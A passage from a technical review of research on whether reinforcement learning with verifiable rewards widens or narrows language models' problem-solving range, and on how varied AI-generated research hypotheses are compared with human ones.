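The paper compares pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained with RLVR. For text-only math, the starting models were base models, including several versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For programming and for math problems with images, the starting models had already had other post-training, so only the text-only math results compare RLVR with a true base model. Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and gave the base models no worked examples.

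The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models passed them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in math and science, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

Two later papers give numbers for the crossing points. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the math version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a curve for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The table also covers MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

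| Benchmark | pass@1, base → trained | Base model overtakes between | pass@256, base → trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | k = 4 and 8 | 96.2% → 93.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | k = 8 and 16 | 53.3% → 46.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 25.1% | k = 64 and 256 | 69.1% → 68.3% |

The AIME gap at k = 256 is two problems, 16 against 14. On Omni-MATH, Yue and colleagues report that the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4.

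The crossover is also less universal than the paper's summary suggests. In its comparison of six RLVR algorithms at k = 256, three beat the base model on held-out Omni-MATH problems and all six beat it on MATH-500, though never by more than 1.2 points.

To see whether the trained models solved anything new, Yue and colleagues listed the problems each version solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those. They also measured the probability of the trained model's answers under the base model, and these looked like answers the base model already tends to write. That check covered only two problems, so it gives little support to the broad claim that all of the trained model's reasoning already exists in the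 base model.

Simple adjustments did not close the gap. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead at large k. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

Imitating a stronger model had the opposite effect from RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the math version of Qwen2.5-7B after SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above the base model's across the range of k. Yet SFT that drew partly on DeepSeek-R1 caused most of Olmo 3's loss of variety. These are different models, but the results suggest that a model can give much more similar answers and still solve more problems if it learns methods it lacked from its teacher. Low variety alone is therefore poor evidence that a model can solve fewer problems.

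### Two strategies in one model

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of problems and strategy B solves only the other 20%. The base model uses each strategy half the time, regardless of the problem. Every attempt then has a 50% chance of success, so pass@1 is 0.50 and pass@10 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999.

RLVR rewards strategy A on 80% of problems and strategy B on 20%. The tilt formula from the previous section multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(strength × average reward), where the strength is 1/β. At strength 5, the factor is exp(4) = 54.6 for A and exp(1) = 2.7 for B. After rescaling, the model uses A 95.3% of the time and B 4.7%. Its pass@1 is

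0.953 × 0.8 + 0.047 × 0.2 = 0.77

With ten attempts it almost certainly solves every A problem. It misses a B problem if it uses strategy A all ten times, which has a probability of about 0.615. Its pass@10 is therefore

0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.615) = 0.88

The base model is already ahead at k = 3, with 0.875 against 0.827. The table shows what happens at other strengths.

| Strength | Mix of A and B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Average attempts to solve a B problem |
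| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 50% / 50% | 0.500 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 2 |
| 2 | 77% / 23% | 0.661 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 4 |
| 5 | 95% / 5% | 0.772 | 0.877 | 0.998 | 21 |
| 10 | 99.8% / 0.2% | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.844 | 404 |

At strength 5 the model can still use strategy B, but B problems take about ten times as many attempts to solve. Given 100 attempts, it solves nearly all of them. Raising the strength from 5 to 10 adds less than 3 points to pass@1 and multiplies the attempts needed for B problems by another 19. At strength 10 the strategy is gone for most practical purposes, although its probability never reaches zero.

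### The no-free-lunch theorem

Liu generalizes the example to any number of strategies and problems, assuming that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any change in the mix that raises pass@1 then lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. This is because the strategies' probabilities add up to 1, so making one strategy more likely makes another less likely, which lowers the chance of solving the problems that only the other strategy can solve. The result still holds if other strategies sometimes solve those problems, provided they rarely do.

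No change can help some problems without hurting others if and only if every problem can be given a positive weight so that all strategies earn the same weighted score. In the two-strategy example with 100 problems, counting each B problem four times gives both strategies a score of 80, since strategy A earns 80 × 1 and strategy B earns 20 × 4.

The theorem fails if a strategy is merely the best at its own problems and not the only one that can solve them. Liu gives a case with three problems:

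| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy 1 | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Strategy 2 | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Strategy 3 | 96% | 96% | 100% |

Each strategy is the best at one problem. A model that uses strategy 1 for 60% of its attempts and strategy 2 for the rest succeeds on the three problems 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. If it switches entirely to strategy 3, the rates become 96%, 96% and 100%. The switch raises two rates and lowers none, because strategy 3 is nearly as good as strategies 1 and 2 on the problems where each is best. The theorem also fails, more obviously, when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

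Even when the theorem holds, a loss on some problem need not make the pass@k curves cross. To get a crossover, Liu also assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. Under this assumption, training makes the hardest problems even harder, and those problems determine pass@k when k is large. If a generally successful strategy can also solve them occasionally, the loss falls on other problems and the curves may not cross.

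The theorem can't settle whether RLVR can add reasoning ability, though Liu presents it as doing so. It rules out new ability by assuming that each strategy's success rate on each problem stays fixed and that training changes only how often the model uses each strategy. A real model might also learn to carry out strategy B with fewer mistakes, or to recognize a B problem. Liu shows that if every problem had its own mix of strategies, ideal training would never lower the chance of success on any problem. Real models fall somewhere between that case and a single mix shared by all problems, since they read the problem before choosing an approach. Experiments are needed to determine whether training improves their skills.

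### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models too much credit. A program that checks only the final number accepts a correct answer even if the reasoning is nonsense, and with hundreds of attempts this will happen often. They propose CoT-pass@k, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought.

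One study compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding right answers should improve reasoning that the program never checks. Suppose 20% of a model's chains of thought are correct, and that correct chains lead to a right answer 90% of the time and faulty ones 30%. The average reward is then 0.42. Correct chains average 0.48 above that and faulty ones 0.12 below, so training shifts the model toward correct reasoning. This holds only on average, because a faulty chain that happens to reach the right answer still gets the full reward.

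Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. They took the GSM8K problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where lucky guesses should be most common. The base model solved 25 of these, 24 with at least one correct chain of thought. The trained model also solved 25, 23 with a correct chain. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 out of 6 for the base model and 4 out of 6 for the trained one. The samples are small, but they contain no evidence that the base model guesses more. The programming results are harder to explain by guessing, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance.

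The two teams' evidence conflicts, and neither team's is very strong. In one study people read a few dozen chains, and in the other a small judge model rated thousands. Wen and colleagues checked the judge by hand, but if it was more likely to accept faulty reasoning in text that looked like a trained model's polished output, its ratings would favor the trained model at every k.

### Coverage and reliability

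Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *Beyond Pass@k*. One of their test sets, on probability, has only 30 possible answers, so random guessing has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. The base model they tested reached a pass@k of 100% on this set after 8,192 attempts, but that doesn't show it can solve every problem of that kind.

Their alternative is Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At τ = 0.8, for example, it counts only problems that the model gets right at least 80% of the time. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this measure over all values of τ:

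pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, all values of τ count equally. At k = 256, more than 99% of the weight falls on values below 0.02. Pass@256 therefore depends almost entirely on which problems a model can solve at least occasionally, and hardly at all on how reliably it solves them.

The difference was large on five kinds of math problem from the OMEGA collection, where the test problems differed from those used in training. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already gone through some post-training. It solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After GRPO, these figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. KL-Cov, a variant that limits the loss of entropy during training, did best on both, with 33.6% and 23.3%. On these tasks, keeping more variety during training went together with higher reliability.

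For research, the two parts of this objection deserve different weight. When a test has a short list of possible answers, guessing inflates the score of any model that spreads its answers widely, which is a flaw in the test. But low reliability is acceptable when the purpose is to search. A researcher with a good way of checking proofs would be happy with a model that found a correct one once in 200 attempts.

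### Real gains hidden by overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls, but argue that this does not show an absence of new ability. Their explanation starts from how RLVR spends its effort. In a typical setup the model tries each training problem eight times. If even one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

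1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 − 10⁻¹⁵

Further training on such a problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. They call this overtraining. In their run of 20 passes through the training data, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The two-strategy table shows the same pattern between strengths 5 and 10, and it is consistent with the late losses that Yue and colleagues saw on Omni-MATH.

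One test for new abilities used 265 problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. After two training passes, the trained model solved 70 of them. By the end of training, it solved 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

The losses are better established than the gains. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts can easily fail in one set of 256 attempts and succeed once in the next, without having changed. Only 3 of the 70 early gains had five or more correct answers. At the end, 3 of the 38 remaining gains did, whereas 32 of the 152 losses had at least five correct answers from the base model. The model probably did become able to solve some new problems, but far fewer than 70.

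A second experiment gives stronger support. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes could lower it below the base model's. A method developed after this experiment concentrates on problems with few or no successes. Training with it raised pass@1 above the base model's by 2.5 to 12.7 points on four benchmarks, and pass@256 was equal or higher on all four. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved 19 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model.

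This result is hard to reconcile with Liu's conclusion that a higher pass@1 always comes with a lower pass@k at large k. Liu could answer that the drop appears beyond 256 attempts, which would be hard to refute, but that drop would not affect someone who never makes more than 256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues report a single training run per method, all on models of about 7 billion parameters, so a gain of three problems on a 30-problem exam is weak evidence.

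Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, studied the same question in a far larger model by applying RLVR directly to a trillion-parameter base model. During early training, pass@1024 rose and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening, with each side of the dispute right about a different phase.

Training taught the model to write out step-by-step solutions, which the base model rarely did. Some of the early rise in pass@1024 could come from this change rather than from new mathematical ideas. Tang and colleagues themselves call the model's pretrained knowledge "a rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning cannot get past.

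The crossover is mostly a finding about small models on problems that are hard for them. Several 2026 models in their comparison table solve more than 95% of AIME 2026 problems at the first attempt, so a base model has almost no room to do better on problems like these, however many attempts it gets. None of these studies tested whether the crossover reappears when the strongest models work on problems at the limits of their ability.

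### Reasoning that the prompt had switched off

Some apparent gains from RLVR come from undoing a handicap in the test. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that either writes out its reasoning or answers directly, depending on the template (the fixed text placed around the user's question). They trained the model with the template that turns thinking off, then tested it on 250 difficult competition problems.

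| Model | Thinking template | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLVR | off | 25.8% | 89.6% |
| After RLVR | off | 62.9% | 92.8% |
| Before RLVR | on | 61.4% | 92.8% |
| After RLVR | on | 68.6% | 93.2% |

With thinking off, RLVR raised pass@1 by 37 points and pass@256 by about 3. Turning thinking on in the untrained model raises both scores by almost the same amounts, so these gains are weak evidence that RLVR made the model far more capable or widened the range of problems it can solve. With thinking on in both versions, the gain in pass@1 shrinks to 7 points and the difference in pass@256 to 0.4, which is one problem out of 250.

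Lin and colleagues also traced the handicap to a single direction in the model's weights, which they identified from the model's own outputs without using any correct answers. Shifting the weights along this direction raised accuracy on a separate set of problems from 44.0% to 57.8% and made the answers about four times as long, though they used a trained model to choose the size of the shift. Most of the early benefit of training came from the same few directions. The rest came from small changes spread across the network, which made the model better at recovering from an error planted in its reasoning. RLVR therefore taught this model something, but less than one would infer from the raw scores.

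The same experiment helps explain why CoT-pass@k and ordinary pass@k can disagree. On 50 especially hard problems, the untrained model with thinking off reached the right answer at least once on 48%, but a judge model accepted the reasoning on only 16%. Wen and colleagues' suspicion about lucky answers was justified in this setting. The share of problems with accepted reasoning was 52% after training, but the untrained model already reached 50% with thinking on.

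Qwen3-0.6B had already been post-trained before these experiments, so they don't compare RLVR with a base model. They also cover only one very small model and, for the results at large k, one training run of 100 steps. They do show that a pass@k comparison can change completely with the prompt. So Yue and colleagues may have understated what base models could do by giving them no examples.

All of these tests require a complete answer in one turn. Yue and colleagues suggest that an agent that acts, gets feedback and tries again could have new experiences to learn from, and so might exceed its base model's abilities. Pass@(k,T), a measure introduced in April 2026, extends the comparison to agents with tools. In that comparison, reinforcement learning brought gains on tasks that require a sequence of steps, which are closer to research than exam questions are.

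### From known answers to hypotheses

A rare correct answer is useful only if something can recognize it. Dragoi and colleagues describe two hypothetical models with a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the second always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. With a verifier and ten attempts, the first model solves 99.9% of the problems and the second still solves 50%. If there is no verifier and someone has to submit a single answer, both score 50%, so the first model's wider coverage doesn't help.

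When correct answers are rare, the answers that an imperfect check accepts are less likely to be correct. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 5% of incorrect ones. If one answer in ten is correct, 69% of the accepted answers are correct. If one in 256 is correct, only 7% of the accepted answers are, so a researcher would have to follow up about 14 of them to expect to find one correct one. Checks on research ideas are usually much weaker than this.

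A program can compare 256 answers with a benchmark's answer key in seconds, but testing a hypothesis about a battery electrolyte or about deception in language models requires an experiment. The relevant k is therefore the number of experiments a group can run. None of these studies measured where the curves would cross for hypotheses. On the math benchmarks, the base models needed between about 5 and 250 attempts to overtake the trained models. If hypotheses behaved similarly, a group that can test only three would do better with the trained model. The base model's extra coverage would start to help a group that can test hundreds and recognize a success.

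## How models' research ideas compare with those of human researchers

Research hypotheses can't be graded against known correct answers, but they can be compared with the ideas that human researchers had from a similar starting point. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares whole sets of ideas, because a model's proposals can each be novel, feasible and coherent but still follow the same few patterns.

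### A preference for combining earlier work

Chen, Zhao and Cohan collected 11,683 papers, about half from three machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified the earlier papers that most directly shaped it, about six on average. Nine models then each received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea with a motivation and a method.

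Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, classified each idea by the gap that motivates it and the kind of method it uses. The gaps are a contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, missing evidence, disconnected lines of work, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources. The methods are synthesis, extension to broader conditions, making something more robust, formal derivation, measurement, building a tool, or optimization. Chen, Zhao and Cohan call an idea a "bridge" when its motivation is to connect separate lines of work.

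| | Human ideas | Ideas from the nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge motivations | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Synthesis methods | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Effective number of motivation types, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of method types, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

The last two rows convert the study's entropies into effective numbers, as the Vendi score does. The models differ from people mainly in the reasons they give for doing a project, and less in the methods they propose.

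One example of a bridge between papers comes from Gemma 4, an open model from Google. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave the model eight abstracts. One described LangFlow, a language model that produces text by gradually refining noise. Another described TraceRouter, a method that finds and cuts the pathways inside a model that carry harmful content. Gemma 4 proposed using TraceRouter's kind of intervention on models like LangFlow, because such models lack precise controls. The project is reasonable, but anyone who had read the two abstracts could have proposed it.

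ReMoE, a 2026 paper by human researchers, instead starts from a bottleneck and changes one part of an existing system. The system is a model divided into many subnetworks, called experts, with a router that picks a few of them for each token. Fetching experts that are not already in fast memory takes time, so the researchers retrained the router to favor experts it had used recently. Neither example comes from the taxonomy study, but both fit its findings. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan reduced each idea to one main verb, "integrate" described 34.2% of ideas from two of the models and 2.4% of human ideas. "Replace" described 0.9% of those models' ideas and 9.1% of human ideas.

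About 35% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas would need a different type of motivation for the set to match the human distribution. Vague writing does not explain this gap, because the model's ideas scored slightly better than the human ideas on naming a precise bottleneck and on avoiding boilerplate.

The gap between human and model ideas is much larger in machine learning than elsewhere. Bridges made up 14% of human ideas and 59–82% of model ideas on the machine-learning papers, compared with 10% and 24–54% on the *Nature Communications* papers. Synthesis methods made up 3% of human ideas and 9–20% of model ideas on the *Nature Communications* papers. Human methods were also less varied on these papers than on the machine-learning ones, with an effective number of 4.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came close at 4.2. The headline figures therefore overstate the problem for biologists and chemists.

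The task also encourages bridges. Anyone given six abstracts and asked for one idea is likely to combine some of them, and the original prompt described the model as skilled at "synthesizing" ideas. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan tried more neutral wording, the share of bridges fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the new prompt still presented several papers and asked for one idea, so the main encouragement to combine them remained. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers made bridges more common for both models.

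A more serious limitation is that the study compares models' first drafts with human ideas from published papers, which had already survived months of discussion, failed experiments and peer review. Researchers who had just read the same six abstracts might also think of bridges first and discard most of them later. The study shows that models' first proposals differ from published research, but it can't show that scientists' first proposals would be more varied.

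### Similar ideas from different models

Different models seem to produce similar research ideas, so asking several may add little variety. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, found that answers to open-ended questions are similar across models as well as within one model. Given the same earlier papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced research ideas with an average cosine similarity of 0.83. Their similarity to the human idea was 0.72 for Qwen3-8B and 0.78 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some of this difference may be stylistic, because both models answered the same prompt while another model rewrote the human ideas from finished papers. But the result agrees with the small gain that Bisht and colleagues saw when they took ten hypotheses from ten models instead of from one model.

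Wang and colleagues had models write research ideas from sets of eight abstracts. To measure each paper's influence on an idea, they removed its abstract and recorded how much the model's probabilities for the finished text changed. They measured this separately for the idea's motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In 79% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers ranked first in influence on any of the four parts. Two ideas from the same set had the same most influential paper for a given part about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% if each paper were equally likely to rank first.

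Part of this sameness comes simply from the order in which the papers are listed. Even when Wang and colleagues shuffled the list, whichever paper came first received between 22% and 35% of the total influence, depending on the model. Always supplying the same papers in the same order therefore makes the model's ideas more alike.

Changing the papers had a larger effect. Across four models from 2025, ideas based on the same eight papers were 6–18% less varied than ideas based on a topic alone. When Wang and colleagues pooled ideas from ten different sets of papers, four of their five ways of choosing papers gave 10–18% more variety than the topic alone. The gain was smaller in newer models, mostly because their ideas were already more varied without any papers.

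### Hypotheses in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison outside computer science. They collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with smaller shares from social science and chemistry. From each preprint, a language model extracted the research puzzle, its background and the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models received the puzzle and background, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv preprints, partly because models often train on their full text and might remember the authors' hypotheses.

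Nineteen of the models are non-reasoning models, which answer directly, and the other seven are reasoning models, which work through a chain of thought first. For the same paper, hypotheses from the non-reasoning models were more alike than those from any other group. To measure overall spread, Bao and colleagues treated each hypothesis as a step away from its puzzle in embedding space and calculated how much the steps varied. The reasoning models' hypotheses were more spread out than the non-reasoning models', and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses.

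This result may not contradict the taxonomy study, because the two tasks were different. Chen, Zhao and Cohan's models had to find a gap worth studying, whereas Bao and colleagues gave their models a puzzle that a scientist had already chosen. Reasoning models may produce ideas as varied as people's when given a question, but rely on a few patterns when they have to find one themselves. The measure of spread also does not show how much ten answers from one model to the same puzzle would differ. Finding no significant difference is weaker than showing that two groups are equal. Bao and colleagues list three null results that they tested for equivalence, and this is not one of them.

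Models were less likely than human authors to propose that an effect does not exist. Bao and colleagues counted "substantive" null hypotheses, such as "A has no effect on B", in which the researcher predicts no effect. Human authors proposed at least one in only 0.8% of papers, and all 26 models did so even less often. An agent that could search the web also rarely proposed one. For 90.6% of the papers whose authors proposed a substantive null, no model proposed one.

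Null hypotheses are rare, so the loss affects few papers, but it could matter a great deal in those few because a null can stop a field from pursuing an effect that isn't there. Some of the gap may come from the experiment. One annotator judged that 8% of a sample of puzzles gave away the direction of the authors' hypothesis, and another judged that 18% did, typically through questions such as "how can we enhance…?", to which a null would be an odd answer. Authors also had preliminary results, and some may have settled on the null only after seeing them.

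### What 39 million abstracts can show

Bao and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science published between 2010 and 2025. They used a classifier to find abstracts without a single null statement. These made up an average of 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science. The share had been falling, plausibly because of reforms such as preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis before collecting data. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share rose sharply in both fields, and more so in medicine, where more papers use or study AI.

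They also represented each field as a cloud of paper embeddings. After 2022, the center of each cloud moved away from its 2010 position more quickly, and the change was again larger in medicine. The spread of medical papers around their center briefly grew and then shrank.

The timing suggests that language models may have caused these changes, but the analysis can't show that they did. It does not identify which scientists used a model to develop their ideas. A null statement in an abstract may describe a prediction, a result or a reporting convention, and human annotators could not reliably tell which. Researchers may have moved toward larger datasets, in which real effects more often reach statistical significance. Medical research was also moving away from pandemic topics in those years, which could have changed both what it studied and what it found.

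Bao and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that models remove null statements when polishing scientists' writing. They asked a model to polish 100,000 arXiv abstracts from 2019 and found no change in the share of null statements. But they had excluded arXiv from their main study, partly because few of its papers test hypotheses, so the check is weak evidence about medical abstracts. They describe the whole literature analysis as descriptive.

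### Predicting what researchers will work on next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents running on six language models search the literature up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They then compared the proposals with the papers that people published in each area between January and August 2026.

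Zhong and colleagues summarized each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model then judged which headings matched. Papers by different researchers seldom match closely, so they compared the 2026 papers with one another and used the result as the human level. On average, the agents' proposals reached 18% of that level.

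The table gives the share of 2026 papers on machine-learning systems that had a match under each heading when each agent received a research topic.

| | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models propose the research directions people pursue but not the approaches people take. In their ReMoE example, the human researchers addressed slow fetching of experts by retraining the router. One AI proposal for the same problem was to predict which experts would be needed next, without changing the network. But another proposal from the same model was to retrain the router, so models do sometimes arrive at the human approach.

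The conclusion holds better for DeepSeek-V4-Flash than for Llama 4 Scout. In code generation, Llama 4 Scout reached 25% of the human level on problems and 39% on approaches, the reverse of the expected order. The conclusion also holds only if "directions" is read broadly, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched fewer than 2% of the specific problems in the table. The evidence that it reaches human directions comes from task and method labels in automated research. In the best setup, its proposals covered nearly all of the tasks and methods that people worked on, weighted by how common they were, but only about half of the combinations of task and method.

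That setup, which assigned topics and let agents read earlier proposals, produced 3,441 different combinations of task and method, compared with 2,871 in the same number of human papers. Without an assigned topic, the same model produced 710. In machine-learning systems, assigning topics to K2 Horizon, another of the six models, raised its idea diversity score from 49% to 83%, close to the human papers' 85%. But its match with human ideas rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%, compared with a human level of 13.6%. Low variety therefore isn't the main reason the proposals miss the approaches people take.

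More proposals did not help much either. The human level had an advantage, because each paper could match any of thousands of others, while most sets of proposals contained 300. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two models write as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times as many as before. The match rose slowly and stopped rising well below the human level.

Matching human papers is an imperfect measure of quality, because a good new idea would have no match in them. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Broad proposals may be easier to match. However, the reviewers, who did not know which documents came from AI, expected proposals without a human match to succeed less often than those with one. Researchers in 2026 also knew things that the agents could not, including each other's early results and developments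 since the literature was frozen.

### Counting valid explanations

Published papers contain only a sample of the good ideas that were available. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by using puzzles small enough for a program to list every valid answer. In the first, a model is given a record of which variables change when another is disturbed, and has to propose causal diagrams that fit. In the second, it is given the top view of a stack of blocks and has to propose arrangements that could produce that view. In the third, it is given the traits of pairs of parents and their offspring and has to propose logical rules that connect them. Each puzzle has many valid answers, much as several mechanisms can explain the same experiment.

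Each model made as many proposals as there were valid answers. A program then counted how many proposals were valid and how many of those were new. On the hardest version of the third puzzle, the results per 100 proposals were:

| Model | Valid | Valid and new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 47 |
| Grok 4 | 41 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37 | 24 |
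| GPT-4o | 68 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 | 11 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the two non-reasoning models, gave the most valid answers but mostly repeated themselves. They would have ranked first on a test that counted only valid answers. GPT-5 made more invalid proposals than repeated ones. On the hardest causal puzzle, which has a simpler structure, GPT-5 found 99% of the valid diagrams, while GPT-4o found 7%.

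The *HypoSpace* scores measure whether a model can keep adding to a list without repeating itself, although the paper describes the samples as independent. The hardest block puzzle had 27 valid answers. Even a perfect sampler, equally likely to give any of them, would find only about 64% of them on average in 27 independent tries. GPT-5 found 98.8%, so it must have had access to its earlier proposals, and the paper's formula for generating a proposal does include them.

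The program can also overcount distinct answers on the logic puzzle, because it merges only some equivalent rules. Two formulas can count as different hypotheses even if they make the same prediction in every case. All seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Whether reasoning narrows or widens the range

In the studies by Bao and colleagues and by Chen, Lin and colleagues, reasoning models produced more varied output than non-reasoning ones. But those studies compared different models, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its use of a chain of thought. Changing the amount of reasoning within one model is a better test, and the studies that did so had conflicting results.

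When Chen, Zhao and Cohan turned on thinking mode, bridges rose from 49.7% to 71.1% of ideas for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The effective number of motivation types fell from 3.6 to 2.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 3.8 to 3.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* (2026) reports the opposite trend in over 300,000 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated from single scientific keywords. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the embedding distance between ideas for the same keyword by 13–36%, with no detectable change in how judge models rated the ideas' originality, feasibility or clarity.

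The ten hypotheses in the materials example have an average similarity of 0.72 and a Vendi score of about 3.1. Increasing their average distance by the same 13–36% would raise the score to between 3.4 and 4.0. This gain is worthwhile, but the ten hypotheses would still contain a lot of repetition.

Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Chen, Zhao and Cohan looked at the kinds of idea across thousands of prompts, with one idea per prompt, while the reasoning-effort study compared many ideas for the same keyword. Suppose a model without reasoning gives five nearly identical bridges between fields and five nearly identical measurement proposals for one keyword. With reasoning, it gives ten bridges that each connect different fields. The ideas differ more from one another on average, but they are all of one kind.

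This can't be the whole explanation, because a within-prompt measure can fall as well as rise when reasoning is turned on. Wang and colleagues turned it on in four open models and measured embedding distance, as the reasoning-effort study did. Average distance across all ideas for a topic fell from 0.424 to 0.413. Their averages imply that distance between ideas from the same prompt also fell, from about 0.36 to 0.34.

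| Study | What changed | What it measured | Effect of more reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, Zhao and Cohan | Thinking off or on, two models | Kinds of idea across prompts | Fewer kinds |
| The reasoning-effort study | Low or high effort, three models | Distance between ideas for one keyword | 13–36% greater |
| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning off or on, four models | Distance between ideas within and across sets of papers | Slightly smaller |
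| Bao and colleagues | 19 non-reasoning and 7 reasoning models | Spread of hypotheses around given puzzles | Greater |
| Chen, Lin and colleagues | 2 non-reasoning and 5 reasoning models | Distinct valid answers | More |

Several other differences could explain the conflict. The three models in the reasoning-effort study were among the strongest of their time, while Wang and colleagues used open models with about 30 billion parameters. More effort may lead a model that already reasons to consider alternatives, whereas turning reasoning on in a weaker model may make it converge on its most likely answer. A single keyword also constrains ideas less than eight abstracts do. Wang and colleagues' reasoning runs also used a sampling cutoff that discards the least likely tokens, which may have lowered variety slightly, while the other runs used the default setting. Even among their four models,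 three became less varied with reasoning on and Gemma 4 became more varied.

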